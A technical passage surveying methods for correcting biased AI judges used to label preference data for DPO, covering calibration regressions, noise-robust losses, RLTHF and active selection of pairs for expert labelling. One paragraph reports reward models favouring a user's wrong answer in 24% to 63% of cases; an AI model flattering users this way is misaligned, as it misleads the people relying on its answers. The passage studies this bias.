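A judge can be calibrated over all pairs and still be biased. Suppose a judge makes some picks with 70% confidence, and experts agree with 90% of those that favour the shorter answer but only 50% of those that favour the longer one. If both kinds are equally common, the judge looks calibrated even though it overrates long answers. Rescaling the scores cannot remove this bias. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) maps the distribution of judge scores onto that of human scores, but this cannot remove the bias either, because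 it never changes which of two answers scores higher. The correction has to use length as well as the score.

### Fitting the judge's scores to expert labels

Logistic regression can do this in four steps.

1. Obtain the judge's probability for each pair in the calibration set. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists several ways: query the judge repeatedly and average its choices, ask it for a number, read off the probabilities of the tokens that stand for each answer, or convert the difference between two reward-model scores with Bradley–Terry.
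2. Convert the probability to log-odds, and record features that may mislead the judge, such as the difference in length and the order of the answers.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the expert label from these numbers.
4. Apply the fitted formula to the pairs that have only a model label.

With length and position as the suspected nuisances, the formula is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{expert prefers answer 1})}{P(\text{expert prefers answer 2})} = a + b\,s + c\,\Delta L$$

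Answer 1 is the one the judge saw first, s is the judge's log-odds in favour of answer 1, and ΔL is how much longer answer 1 is than answer 2, in hundreds of words. If b is below 1, the judge's scores are too extreme. The constant a captures the effect of position, provided the experts saw the answers in a separately chosen random order.

Suppose the fit gives a = −0.2, b = 0.6 and c = −0.5. In one pair, the judge gives answer 1 an 80% chance, and answer 1 is 200 words longer:

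| | Log-odds for answer 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 1.39 | 80% |
| After multiplying by 0.6 | 0.83 | 70% |
| After correcting for position (−0.2) | 0.63 | 65% |
| After correcting for length (−0.5 × 2) | −0.37 | 41% |

The judge's clear preference for answer 1 becomes a slight preference for answer 2.

The same fit measures the judge's bias. When experts are evenly split on a pair, the left side of the formula is zero, so the judge's log-odds are (0.2 + 0.5ΔL)/0.6. If the answers are equally long, the judge gives the first one a 58% chance of being better. If the first one is 100 words longer, that rises to 76%.

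Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed this method in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* for judges that may also declare ties or give graded scores. When a judge reasons before it decides, they sample its verdict 50 times, because the token probabilities after one line of reasoning reflect only that reasoning. They also add a small constant, such as 0.01, to every probability because a judge that is always certain would otherwise have infinite log-odds.

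They tested six judges on two datasets with human labels, one of graded answers and one of users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. With only 20 to 320 human labels and no nuisance features, the fit improved on the raw judges in accuracy, calibration and the probability given to the human labels. Adding features could improve the predictions further, but most of the gain came from rescaling the scores. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) likewise finds that simple ways of combining several judges often capture most of the useful signal, and that more complex ones help only when there are enough labels. A developer with a few hundred labels should therefore use few features.

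Maia Polo and colleagues then examined 47 features on the full datasets. All six judges scored long answers lower than people did, the opposite of the bias developers usually correct for, so a standard length penalty would have moved these judges further from human preferences. The judges also overrated bold text on Chatbot Arena and underrated creative or engaging answers. On technical questions the differences were not statistically significant, though splitting the data left fewer labels, which made differences harder to detect.

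The length coefficient may reflect noise in the judge's scores as well as bias. If people tend to prefer longer answers because they contain more, and the judge's scores are noisy, length helps predict the human choice even if the judge has no length bias. The estimated bias was smallest for GPT-4.1 and largest for the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano, which is consistent with noise contributing to it. Maia Polo and colleagues call their coefficients descriptive associations rather than causal effects. This hardly matters for relabelling, because the formula only has to predict what experts would choose.

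### Training on the corrected probabilities

Write u for the margin of answer 1 over answer 2, ℓ(u) = −log σ(u) for the DPO loss, and p for the corrected probability that experts prefer answer 1. Soft-label DPO weights the two possible labels by their probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = p\,\ell(u) + (1-p)\,\ell(-u)$$

This is CREAM's loss with a separate p for each pair instead of one shared consistency rate. The gradient of a pair's loss with respect to u is σ(u) − p. In the worked pair, at the start of training, the raw model label would push the policy towards answer 1 with a gradient of magnitude 0.50, while the soft label pushes it towards answer 2 with magnitude 0.09.

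*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) averages the probabilities of the two answers geometrically, with weights p and 1 − p, where p is the soft label. This multiplies the margin inside the loss by 2p − 1, so a pair labelled 50% has no effect, whereas soft-label DPO pulls its margin back to zero. The method beat its baselines on summaries, dialogue and planning, but its soft labels came from language models.

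A developer who wants ordinary hard labels can drop pairs with probabilities near 50%, such as 40% to 60%, and label each remaining pair with the more probable preference. The pair in the worked example would be dropped. Dropping these pairs avoids training on labels that are little better than guesses, but training still treats a remaining pair at 65% as certain. It also removes pairs that could teach the policy not to prefer either answer.

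When the judge is merely noisy, soft labels move the policy less than the experts' preferences would justify. The regression gives a small b, which pulls all probabilities towards 50%, including those of pairs on which experts are nearly unanimous.

### Noise-corrected DPO

If the judge's errors are random, a developer can undo the weakening instead. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label is flipped with the same probability e, below one half. If u now stands for the margin of the answer labelled as the winner, their loss, rDPO, is

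$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(u) - e\,\ell(-u)}{1-2e}$$

To see why it works, take a pair whose correct label would give the loss ℓ(u). With probability 1 − e the label is correct and the formula applies as written. With probability e the label is reversed, and u and −u change places. In the average of the two cases, the terms in ℓ(−u) cancel and those in ℓ(u) add up to

$$\frac{(1-e)^2 - e^2}{1-2e}\,\ell(u) = \ell(u)$$

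On average, the corrected loss on flipped labels therefore equals the ordinary loss on correct ones. If a share p′ of the labels favours an answer, the effective share under the corrected loss is (p′ − e)/(1 − 2e). With e = 0.4, the weakened preference of 58% from the earlier example becomes (0.58 − 0.40)/0.20 = 90%, its original value. Label smoothing, which uses 1 − e as a soft label for every pair, would weaken the 58% further to 52%.

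The correction makes training noisier. Since ℓ(−u) = ℓ(u) + u, the loss equals ℓ(u) − u·e/(1 − 2e). At e = 0.4, the gradient with respect to u has magnitude 2.5 instead of 0.5 at the start of training, even for wrong labels. In Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as DPO needs with correct ones, or 4 times as many at e = 0.25 and 25 times as many at e = 0.4. Because of the term in u, the loss on a single pair also has no lower limit, as with Debiased DPO.

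Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the loss on positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward and flipping 40% of 10,000 labels at random. After 1,000 steps, rDPO reached a mean reward of 0.99, the same as with correct labels, compared with 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for label smoothing. They had removed pairs with nearly equal rewards, which made the task easier. On human-labelled dialogue data with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and e set to 0.1, rDPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for label smoothing.

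Their theory takes the judge's error rate e as known, and in practice they suggest tuning it by cross-validation. With a calibration set, a developer can estimate e from how often the judge disagrees with the expert labels, but small errors in the estimate matter when e is high. If 500 expert labels give an estimate of 40%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 44%, and the factor e/(1 − 2e) ranges from about 1.3 to 3.9.

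Disagreement between the judge and the experts also overstates the judge's flip rate when the experts themselves are divided. Suppose experts prefer an answer 70% of the time, and a perfect judge independently prefers it at the same rate. Their labels will differ 42% of the time. Using 0.42 as the flip rate e would turn the 70% preference into (0.70 − 0.42)/0.16, or 175%, which no policy can match. Estimating e on pairs where several experts agree would avoid this, though a judge probably makes fewer mistakes on such clear pairs.

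### Why one flip rate cannot describe a bias

In the padding example, the judge preferred the padded answer in 60% of mixed pairs, while experts preferred it in 45%. If the flip rate e is set to the disagreement rate of 15%, noise-corrected DPO would strengthen the wrong preference, raising the 60% to (0.60 − 0.15)/0.70, or 64%. Correcting with a single flip rate can only move a preference further from one half, so it cannot fix a preference that the judge has reversed.

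The correction needs both of that judge's error rates, which were 27% where experts prefer the plain answer and zero where they prefer the padded one. With these rates, the estimated share of cases where experts prefer the padded answer is (0.60 − 0.27)/(1 − 0.27), or about 45%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) measures the corresponding agreement rates for judges that compare Alpaca-13B with other models: how often the judge agrees with people who prefer Alpaca, and how often with people who prefer the other model.

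A developer can also put the bias directly into the DPO loss, as Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) do in *BA-DPO*:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(u + \theta\,\Delta)$$

Δ is 1 if only the labelled winner has a declared attribute such as padding, −1 if only the loser has it, and 0 otherwise. The parameter θ is the labeller's bias towards the attribute. In the padding example, θ would be 0.606, which is the judge's reward for padding (0.405) minus the experts' (−0.201). The policy then learns less from a pair in which only the winner is padded, because the bias already accounts for part of the preference.

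Ferrara and colleagues prove that the labels alone cannot determine a bias that all labellers share, because raising θ and lowering the policy's preference for padding to match leaves the probability of every label unchanged. However, if two labellers judge some of the same mixed pairs, their labels determine the difference between their biases. A calibration set provides these shared pairs for the judge and the experts. If we take the experts' preferences as the standard and set their θ to zero, the difference equals the judge's θ.

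The experiments kept the attribute about as common as in the reference policy instead of using such a standard. In one, simulated annotators favoured answers signed with certain first names. DPO raised the favoured group's share from an even split to 96%, and the corrected loss removed 81% to 95% of that shift. With real annotators who preferred longer answers, the corrected loss removed about half of the increase in length. This does not prove that it served those annotators better, since some may have wanted the extra length.

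### Training a judge to state probabilities

Instead of correcting a judge's scores afterwards, Li and colleagues trained judges to write down the probability that a population of people would prefer one answer. They compared two approaches with the same number of labels. For supervised fine-tuning, they collected ten labels on each of 5,000 pairs and taught the model to write the average. For reinforcement learning, they used one label on each of 50,000 pairs and rewarded the stated probability q by the Brier rule:

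$$R = 1 - (q-y)^2$$

Here y is 1 or 0 according to the label. The average reward is highest when the stated probability matches how often people prefer the answer. If they prefer it 70% of the time, stating 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.79, while stating 1 gives 0.70. Li and colleagues also tried a logarithmic reward, which penalises confident mistakes much more heavily.

| | Gemma 9B, agreement | Gemma 9B, calibration error | Qwen 7B, agreement | Qwen 7B, calibration error |
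|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, no training | 80.7% | 0.129 | 73.8% | 0.210 |
| Temperature scaling | 80.7% | 0.083 | 74.0% | 0.153 |
| Fine-tuning on averages | 83.1% | 0.097 | 82.6% | 0.134 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier | 87.1% | 0.088 | 85.8% | 0.102 |
| Reinforcement learning, logarithmic | 85.5% | 0.114 | 82.4% | 0.147 |

The Brier reward gave the best agreement for both models. It also reduced position bias. The trained Qwen judge gave the same verdict in both answer orders on 90% of pairs, up from 65% before training. However, temperature scaling, which fits a single constant, gave Gemma a slightly lower calibration error than the Brier reward did, contrary to Li and colleagues' claim to beat the simple calibration methods on every measure.

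All of the training labels came from Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash rather than from people. The model took on a randomly chosen persona each time to imitate the variety of human opinion. The agreement and calibration figures in the table therefore measure how well one model reproduces the opinions of a population simulated by another. On 1,000 pairs, each labelled by three human experts, the Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward agreed with the majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. Li and colleagues did not report calibration against those experts or train a policy with the judge. They also used 50,000 training labels, far more than a small expert-labelled set could supply.

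### The "AI flavor" trial

In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) trained a policy on labels from a judge described as calibrated. "AI flavor" is the stock phrasing by which Chinese readers recognise machine-written text. The trial was very small, using a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short Chinese essays in response to 32 prompts.

To calibrate the judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, Qian tested it on 16 pairs with known answers. It needed to get at least 75% right to be used, and it got all 16 right. Qian did not compare the judge's probabilities with expert preferences. The judge then labelled 382 pairs of the policy's answers twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time, and Qian kept the 307 pairs on which the two verdicts matched.

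Training on 89 of these pairs with DPO gave a win rate of 83% against the starting model, with a 95% interval from 71% to 94%, in 24 comparisons decided by the same judge on eight unseen prompts. A second attempt with 240 pairs reduced the median answer to 75 characters, although the task asked for about 300. The judge had picked the shorter answer in 68% of the consistent pairs. Reversing the order had filtered out position bias but not the preference for short answers, which doesn't depend on order.

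Training only on pairs of nearly equal length still shortened the answers. Adding a term that imitates the winning answers restored some of the length, but at a high weight it also removed the improvement in style. The fifth attempt used a lower weight, reached a win rate of 77% and was indistinguishable from the first in a direct comparison. Each attempt restarted from the same model and drew on the same pool of answers, so these are not successive rounds of the kind described earlier. They do show that a judge's length preference entered a policy after the judge had passed its test. Qian notes that the link between the judge's preferences and people's remains unconfirmed.

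### New answers and new biases

A fitted correction holds for answers like those in the calibration set. Suppose the length differences in the worked example never exceeded 200 words when the developer fitted the regression. In a later round, the judge gives 95% to an answer 600 words longer than the other. The formula lowers this to 19%, but it does so by extending a straight line to a length difference that no expert has judged. If the judge is the policy itself, the developer has to refit the regression after each round anyway.

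Earlier attempts to correct reward models have introduced new biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. Each model compared an incorrect solution of about 180 words with a correct one that was either similar in length or padded to about 480 words. An older reward model chose the correct solution more often when it was padded. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to prevent a preference for long answers, chose the incorrect solution more often when the correct one was padded.

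Fein and colleagues found the direction in the reward models' internal activations that separates long correct solutions from short ones, and removed it. This reduced the length bias. Similar corrections reduced the bias against uncertain wording and, in some models, the bias towards certain positions. When the reward models were used to choose the best of 64 answers, the length correction raised length-controlled win rates for four of the five models and average accuracy on mathematics from 62.1% to 62.8%.

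The method failed for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Even on questions they could answer correctly, the reward models favoured a wrong answer suggested by the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the sycophancy direction also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other losses. A preference for the writing style of particular language models also appeared too entangled with other signals for a simple correction.

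Correcting one bias can also move the policy towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. They used four random seeds for each penalty strength.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
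| Confidence stated by the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ability of confidence to separate right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have thought the penalty had worked. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, which rules out the rest of the training as the cause. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a policy penalised for length drops expressions of doubt, which reward models tend to score poorly anyway. Some of the lost accuracy may instead come from leaving out useful reasoning. They also chose the penalty's strength themselves, so a correction fitted to expert labels might do less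 harm.

A second experiment shows that a length correction can nearly eliminate the correlation it targets and still leave a length bias among answers to the same prompt. The method fits a curve of reward against length over all prompts and subtracts it. Across five reward models, this cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, all four newer models now favoured shorter ones, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. Some prompts need longer answers, so a curve fitted across prompts mixes that need with the judge's bias. The regression above avoids this mistake because it uses the difference in length between two answers to one prompt.

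Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of test answers are not enough, in general, to tell a successful correction from one that substitutes another bias or removes too much. They construct four cases that give identical test results, even when the tester knows the true reward of every answer. The cases differ only in the reference policy, but the four trained policies have different outcomes. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out the substitution of another bias.

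They recommend training a policy on the corrected reward, or at least using that reward to select among a policy's answers, and then measuring true quality along with length, confidence and sycophancy. In iterative preference optimisation, the next round already supplies the answers for this check, but measuring their quality still requires fresh expert labels. A substitution in a trait that nobody measures can also go unnoticed.

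## Choosing which pairs the experts label, and when

Most expert labels in a random sample only confirm the judge's. If the judge is wrong on 10% of pairs, 500 random pairs contain about 50 mistakes. A developer who could predict where the mistakes are would correct several times as many with the same number of labels. Most selection rules use margins to predict mistakes, so they tend to miss the ones a judge makes confidently.

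### RLTHF: labelling the pairs a reward model contradicts

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) presents reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, a method for companies whose own specialists can check only a small part of a dataset.

1. A language model labels every pair, using a prompt that describes the task and the criteria.
2. A reward model trains on these labels.
3. The developer scores all the pairs with the reward model and ranks them by margin. A negative margin means that the reward model scores the labelled loser higher, contradicting a label it was trained on.
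4. The developer finds the bend in the ranked curve above which margins are large, and treats the labels above it as correct. If the margin at the bend is m, labels with margins below −m are reversed without any human check.
5. Experts label a batch of pairs starting just above −m, where the reward model contradicts the label less strongly.
6. A new reward model trains on the expert-labelled pairs, each repeated four times, and on the model-labelled pairs with larger margins. Doubtful model-labelled pairs are left out at first, and more of them return as the labels improve. The process then continues from step 3.

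The ranking finds mistakes because a reward model learns the patterns most labels share, and isolated mistakes don't fit them. Under Bradley–Terry, a margin of −2 means the reward model gives the label only a 12% chance of being right.

Xu and colleagues tested RLTHF on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, using GPT-4o for the model labels. They ran the method on a random quarter of each dataset and added human labels for 4% of that quarter in each iteration. On HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the full dataset (about 9,700 labels). On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7% (about 6,500). In both cases, humans labelled roughly a quarter of the pairs on which the method ran.

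Tests with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini show which steps mattered:

| Reward model accuracy | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels only, at the start | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| After 5 iterations without human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| After 5 iterations with human labels, but no repetition or filtering | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| After 5 iterations of the full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Retraining brought almost no gain without human labels, or when the developer just mixed human labels on selected pairs in with the rest. It helped only when the developer repeated the human labels and left out the doubtful model labels. Xu and colleagues report that RLTHF gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label on HH-RLHF as labelling random pairs, but they describe no repetition or filtering in the random runs. Random pairs might have done much better with the same treatment.

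The final reward model then relabelled the whole dataset, and DPO used the new labels to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy. The win rates below compare the trained policy with the same policy before preference training.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o and random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

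Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, graded these answers, so the win rates do not measure human preferences. With 4,000 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 0.8 points, which makes RLTHF's 2-point lead over full human labelling less certain than its 9-point lead over GPT-4o's labels on HH-RLHF. Xu and colleagues attribute the lead over full human labelling to RLTHF's filtering of noisy pairs.

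To reduce noise, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed those that conflicted with its preferences, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. The resulting "human" labels match that model's preferences, so a reward model in effect stood in for the expert. Another reward model can learn such labels more easily than labels chosen by people. A similar reward model that Huang and colleagues trained on all the original HH-RLHF labels reached only 70.5%, compared with 89.6% here.

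RLTHF's iterations also differ from the rounds of iterative preference optimisation. RLTHF retrains the reward model several times, but the policy generates no new answers, so the pairs stay the same. With new answers each round, the developer would have to recompute the margins, and the reward model might rank those answers less reliably.

### Small margins and early rounds

An older study, *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024), did select pairs from a policy's own new answers. The researchers first trained a Llama 3 8B model on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The model then wrote eight answers to each new prompt, giving 28 possible pairs, and they computed a margin for each pair from the model's implicit reward. PairRM, the reward model described earlier, labelled the selected pairs in place of experts.

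The usual argument for choosing pairs with small margins is that the experts' answers are hardest to predict there. If a model gives one answer a probability p of winning, the information a label adds under Bradley–Terry is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.9. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, use this quantity to choose comparisons in a simulated ranking of 100 items. The argument depends on the model's probabilities being about right.

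In Yang and colleagues' tests, training on the pairs with the smallest margins worked better than training on random pairs, and training on those with the largest margins worked worst. Labelling all 20,000 pairs gave worse results than leaving out the 5,000 with the largest margins. Over three rounds of 5,000 labels each, the policy trained on small-margin pairs kept improving, while the one trained on random pairs improved for a round or two and then declined.

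No model judge labelled the remaining pairs in these experiments, so they show which pairs are useful to train on, and these may not be the pairs whose model labels most need correcting. Yang and colleagues also assumed that every label costs the same, although they acknowledge that some pairs are harder to label. Experts may take longer to compare two nearly equal answers and still disagree.

They also varied the timing. Each schedule used 30,000 prompts in total and labelled one pair for half of them:

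| Prompts in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Win rate judged by PairRM | Win rate judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 19.06% | 12.05% |
| 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 | 19.57% | 13.11% |
| 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 19.41% | 13.49% |

Yang and colleagues recommend using more of the expert labels in the early rounds, because a better early policy produces better answers for the later rounds. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. On a test with 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of more than one percentage point, and the best schedule differs between the two evaluators.

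In Xu and colleagues' tests, dividing the expert labels among several iterations gave up to 4.2 points more accuracy than collecting them all in the first. Smaller batches brought no clear further benefit, so Xu and colleagues suggest about two batches, which also saves training time. The pool of pairs was fixed, so the advantage came only from choosing later pairs with a better reward model. If the policy keeps producing new kinds of answers, there should be a further reason to save some labels for later.

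### Predicting the benefit of a human label

A model judge can be uncertain about a pair and still label it correctly, so rather than select pairs by uncertainty, a developer can try to predict how much a human label would improve on the model's. *Hybrid Preferences*, by Miranda and colleagues (2025), describes a routing method that learns which comparisons to send to people and which to leave to a model.

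Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, give an explicit formula for a related prediction. Their setting is pluralistic alignment, which aims to serve people with differing preferences. A small model predicts what each person would prefer from a profile, and the developer has to decide whose labels to collect. Suppose that this model gives answer 1 a probability p of being preferred and that several stronger reference models give it a probability μ on average. If μ is right, the expected squared error of the model label is

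$$s = \mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2 = (p-\mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu)$$

The first term on the right is large when the small model and the reference models disagree, and the second is large when the reference models are uncertain. If the small model gives a probability of 90% and the reference models give 30%, s is 0.57. If they all give 90%, s is 0.09. A pair to which the small model gives 50% always scores 0.25, so this rule ranks pairs with a confident label that the reference models contradict above pairs with an uncertain label.

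The method, called WAPA, multiplies this score by two more factors. The first is a fixed weight for people whose preferences matter especially to the application. The second is larger for people whom the current labels represent less accurately, and the developer recalculates it after every selection.

Ding and colleagues simulated the selection on datasets of invented people with synthetic preferences. The table below shows the effect of labels for 20% of the comparisons in one dataset, with everyone weighted equally and the second factor off. The score is 100% minus the labels' average squared error, and the last column is calculated from the score.

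| Rule for choosing the comparisons | Score | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 81.87% | 0% |
| Most certain pairs, by implicit reward | 82.86% | 5% |
| Random pairs | 85.53% | 20% |
| Least certain pairs | 86.75% | 27% |
| Largest disagreement among the reference models | 87.37% | 30% |
| WAPA | 90.38% | 47% |
| Best possible choice, with all labels known | 96.75% | 82% |

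Choosing the least certain pairs was only a little better than choosing at random, which suggests that many of the errors were in pairs with more certain labels. Comparing the small model with three stronger models found considerably more of the errors. However, a developer with those stronger models could also use them as the judge, which might leave fewer errors for people to correct. The synthetic preferences may also be easier for language models to predict than real people's preferences.

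The second factor, which favours the people served worst, raised the score of the lowest tenth by a surprisingly small 0.08 to 0.29 points. The fixed weights had a much larger effect. Doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the people sent them over a third of the labels and raised their score by 9 to 10 points, while the average and the lowest tenth both fell. With both factors on, the group with doubled weight still gained about 4 points, and the average fell by at most 0.2.

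Ding and colleagues then trained policies with DPO on the mixed labels. With 20% human labels, WAPA achieved 75% to 86% of the improvement in predicting preferences that 100% human labels would give, compared with 40% to 49% for choosing the least certain pairs. However, the improvement from 100% human labels was only roughly one to two points. In a small blind test, 13 people ranked answers by how well they suited a given profile, and WAPA ranked about the same on average as a policy trained on all the true labels. The raters judged on behalf of invented people, and the policies were trained for only one round.

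### Confident mistakes

Reward margins reveal a mistake only if it conflicts with the judge's other labels. Suppose a judge picks the padded answer in 90% of pairs with one padded and one plain answer, while experts would pick it in 45%. At least half of the labels that favour padding are then wrong. A reward model trained on these labels learns to score padded answers higher, so most of the wrong labels get large positive margins, and RLTHF treats them as correct.

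Most of the negative margins come from pairs where the judge picked the plain answer, probably because it was clearly better. RLTHF would reverse the labels with the most negative margins, making correct labels wrong. Experts would see some of the others and confirm the judge's choice. Those confirmed labels, repeated four times, might gradually weaken the reward model's preference for padding. But the experts would spend their time on labels that were already correct, while the wrong ones stayed in the training set.

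Selecting pairs with small margins misses the same errors, since a judge that strongly favours padding gives large margins to pairs where it wrongly prefers the padded response. When Yang and colleagues chose the pair with the largest margin for each prompt, the implicit reward agreed with PairRM, their standard for correctness, on 63% of pairs, compared with 55% when they chose the smallest. More than a third of the confident predictions were therefore wrong by that standard.

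As a safeguard, Xu and colleagues have users check a sample of high-margin pairs, less than 0.1% of the data, before the first correction. If the users often disagree with the labels, they revise the judge's prompt. This check would catch the judge described above, but it could easily miss a rarer bias. In a dataset the size of HH-RLHF, 0.1% is about 160 pairs. Even if the users agreed with all 160 labels, the error rate among high-margin pairs could still be nearly 2%, or nearly 2,000 mistakes per 100,000 pairs.

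WAPA's reference models can reveal a confident mistake only if they don't share it. If they also overrate padding, p and μ are both high, so the score is low and no expert checks the pair. Random selection is the only kind that doesn't depend on any model's judgments, so some expert labels have to come from randomly chosen pairs, including those on which every model is confident.

### Why chosen pairs distort the correction

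The random-sample correction described earlier estimates the judge's average error on a calibration set and subtracts it. If the developer chose the calibration pairs because they looked doubtful, the estimate applies to doubtful pairs and is wrong for the rest.

Suppose that 10,000 pairs each contain one padded and one plain answer. The judge is unsure about 1,000 of them and confident about 9,000. It favours padding by 30 percentage points too much on the doubtful pairs and by 5 points too much on the confident ones, so its average bias is 7.5 points. The developer has experts label 20% of the doubtful pairs and 2% of the confident ones:

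| | Doubtful pairs | Confident pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Chance of an expert label | 20% | 2% |
| Expected expert labels | 200 | 180 |
| Judge's bias towards padding | 30 points | 5 points |
| Weight of each expert label | 5 | 50 |

An unweighted average over the 380 labelled pairs gives a bias estimate of about 18 percentage points. If the judge prefers the padded answer in 60% of all pairs, subtracting 18 points gives 42%, a clear preference against padding, when the experts in fact slightly prefer the padded answer, at 52.5%.

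Selecting pairs can even create an average bias where there was none. Suppose the judge overrates padding by 10 points in half of the pairs and underrates it by 10 points in the other half. A random sample shows no average bias, but a sample with 90% of its pairs from the first half has an average bias of 8 points towards padding.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how to choose pairs for labelling and tests selection rules on about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, with 17 judges. The rules choose which pairs the judge labels, rather than which pairs humans label as is usual, and the human labels come from a separate sample. The paper measures regret, the loss compared with a policy based on a reference estimate of human preferences. Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain outcome was worse than collecting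 no further labels. It gave an average regret of 0.01342, compared with 0.00886 for the starting model and 0.00488 for random pairs.

Du and colleagues' own rule models the judge's preference as the human preference plus a structured deviation, and favours pairs that help to separate the two. It reduced regret to 1.99, but predicted held-out human choices hardly better than random selection (58.27% compared with 58.22%). To learn how the judges deviate, it also needed 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels, which are not included in the budget of 32 to 512 human labels. In their simulations, a simpler rule can do better when there is too little of this earlier data.

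### Inverse-probability weights

If the developer selects pairs for the experts at random and records each pair's probability of selection, dividing each pair's contribution by that probability removes the distortion. A pair with a 20% chance gets a weight of 5, because it represents five such pairs, and one with a 2% chance gets a weight of 50. In the padding example, the 200 doubtful labels contribute a net 60 errors towards padding and the 180 confident ones contribute 9. The weighted total is 60 × 5 + 9 × 50 = 750, which, divided by 10,000 pairs, gives the correct bias of 7.5 points.

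Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, write the corrected average over N pairs as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f_i + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - f_i)\right)$$

As before, f and Y are the model and expert labels. Here π is the probability that an expert labels the pair (not the policy, as elsewhere), and ξ is 1 if an expert labelled it and 0 otherwise. The average value of ξ/π is therefore 1, so f cancels on average, leaving the mean of the expert labels however inaccurate the judge is. If every pair has the same probability of being labelled, the formula becomes the random-sample correction.

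The same weights can go into the corrected DPO loss, which then divides each pair's correction by π. A disagreement on a pair with a 2% chance of being labelled gets ten times the weight of one on a pair with a 20% chance. This increases the risk, described earlier, that the policy memorises a few pairs.

RLTHF repeats the expert labels on doubtful pairs, so each counts for more than the label on a typical pair, whereas inverse-probability weighting would make each count for less than a label on a confident pair. Repetition may help a reward model learn from rare corrections, but it does not give an unbiased estimate of what experts prefer. Adding weights afterwards would not fix this, because experts never label pairs above RLTHF's cut-off, which leaves no expert labels from those pairs to weight. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) avoids this problem by giving every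 pair at least a minimum probability, set by the user, of being sent for a human label.

### Dividing the budget between random and chosen pairs

Zrnic and Candès show that the estimate is most precise when a pair's probability of getting an expert label is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error. For labels of 0 and 1, this error is the disagreement rate. If the judge disagrees with experts on 40% of the doubtful pairs and 5% of the confident ones, doubtful pairs should be about three times as likely to get an expert label (√(40/5) ≈ 2.8). The ratio of ten in the example was too high.

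The standard errors below are for the estimated share of pairs in which experts prefer the padded answer. Every design uses 380 labels on average, and only the last column assumes that the judge is wrong more often when confident.

| Chance of an expert label, doubtful and confident pairs | Standard error with 5% disagreement on confident pairs | Standard error with 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Random: 3.8% and 3.8% | 1.47 points | 2.10 points |
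| Chosen: 20% and 2% | 1.54 points | 2.60 points |
| Half of each: 11.9% and 2.9% | 1.34 points | 2.19 points |

Choosing strongly by confidence is slightly worse than random sampling in the first case and much worse in the second. The mixture is better than random sampling in the first case and only slightly worse in the second. It also limits the damage from expert mistakes. A single wrong label with a weight of 50 can move the estimate by half a point, compared with about a third of a point under the mixture.

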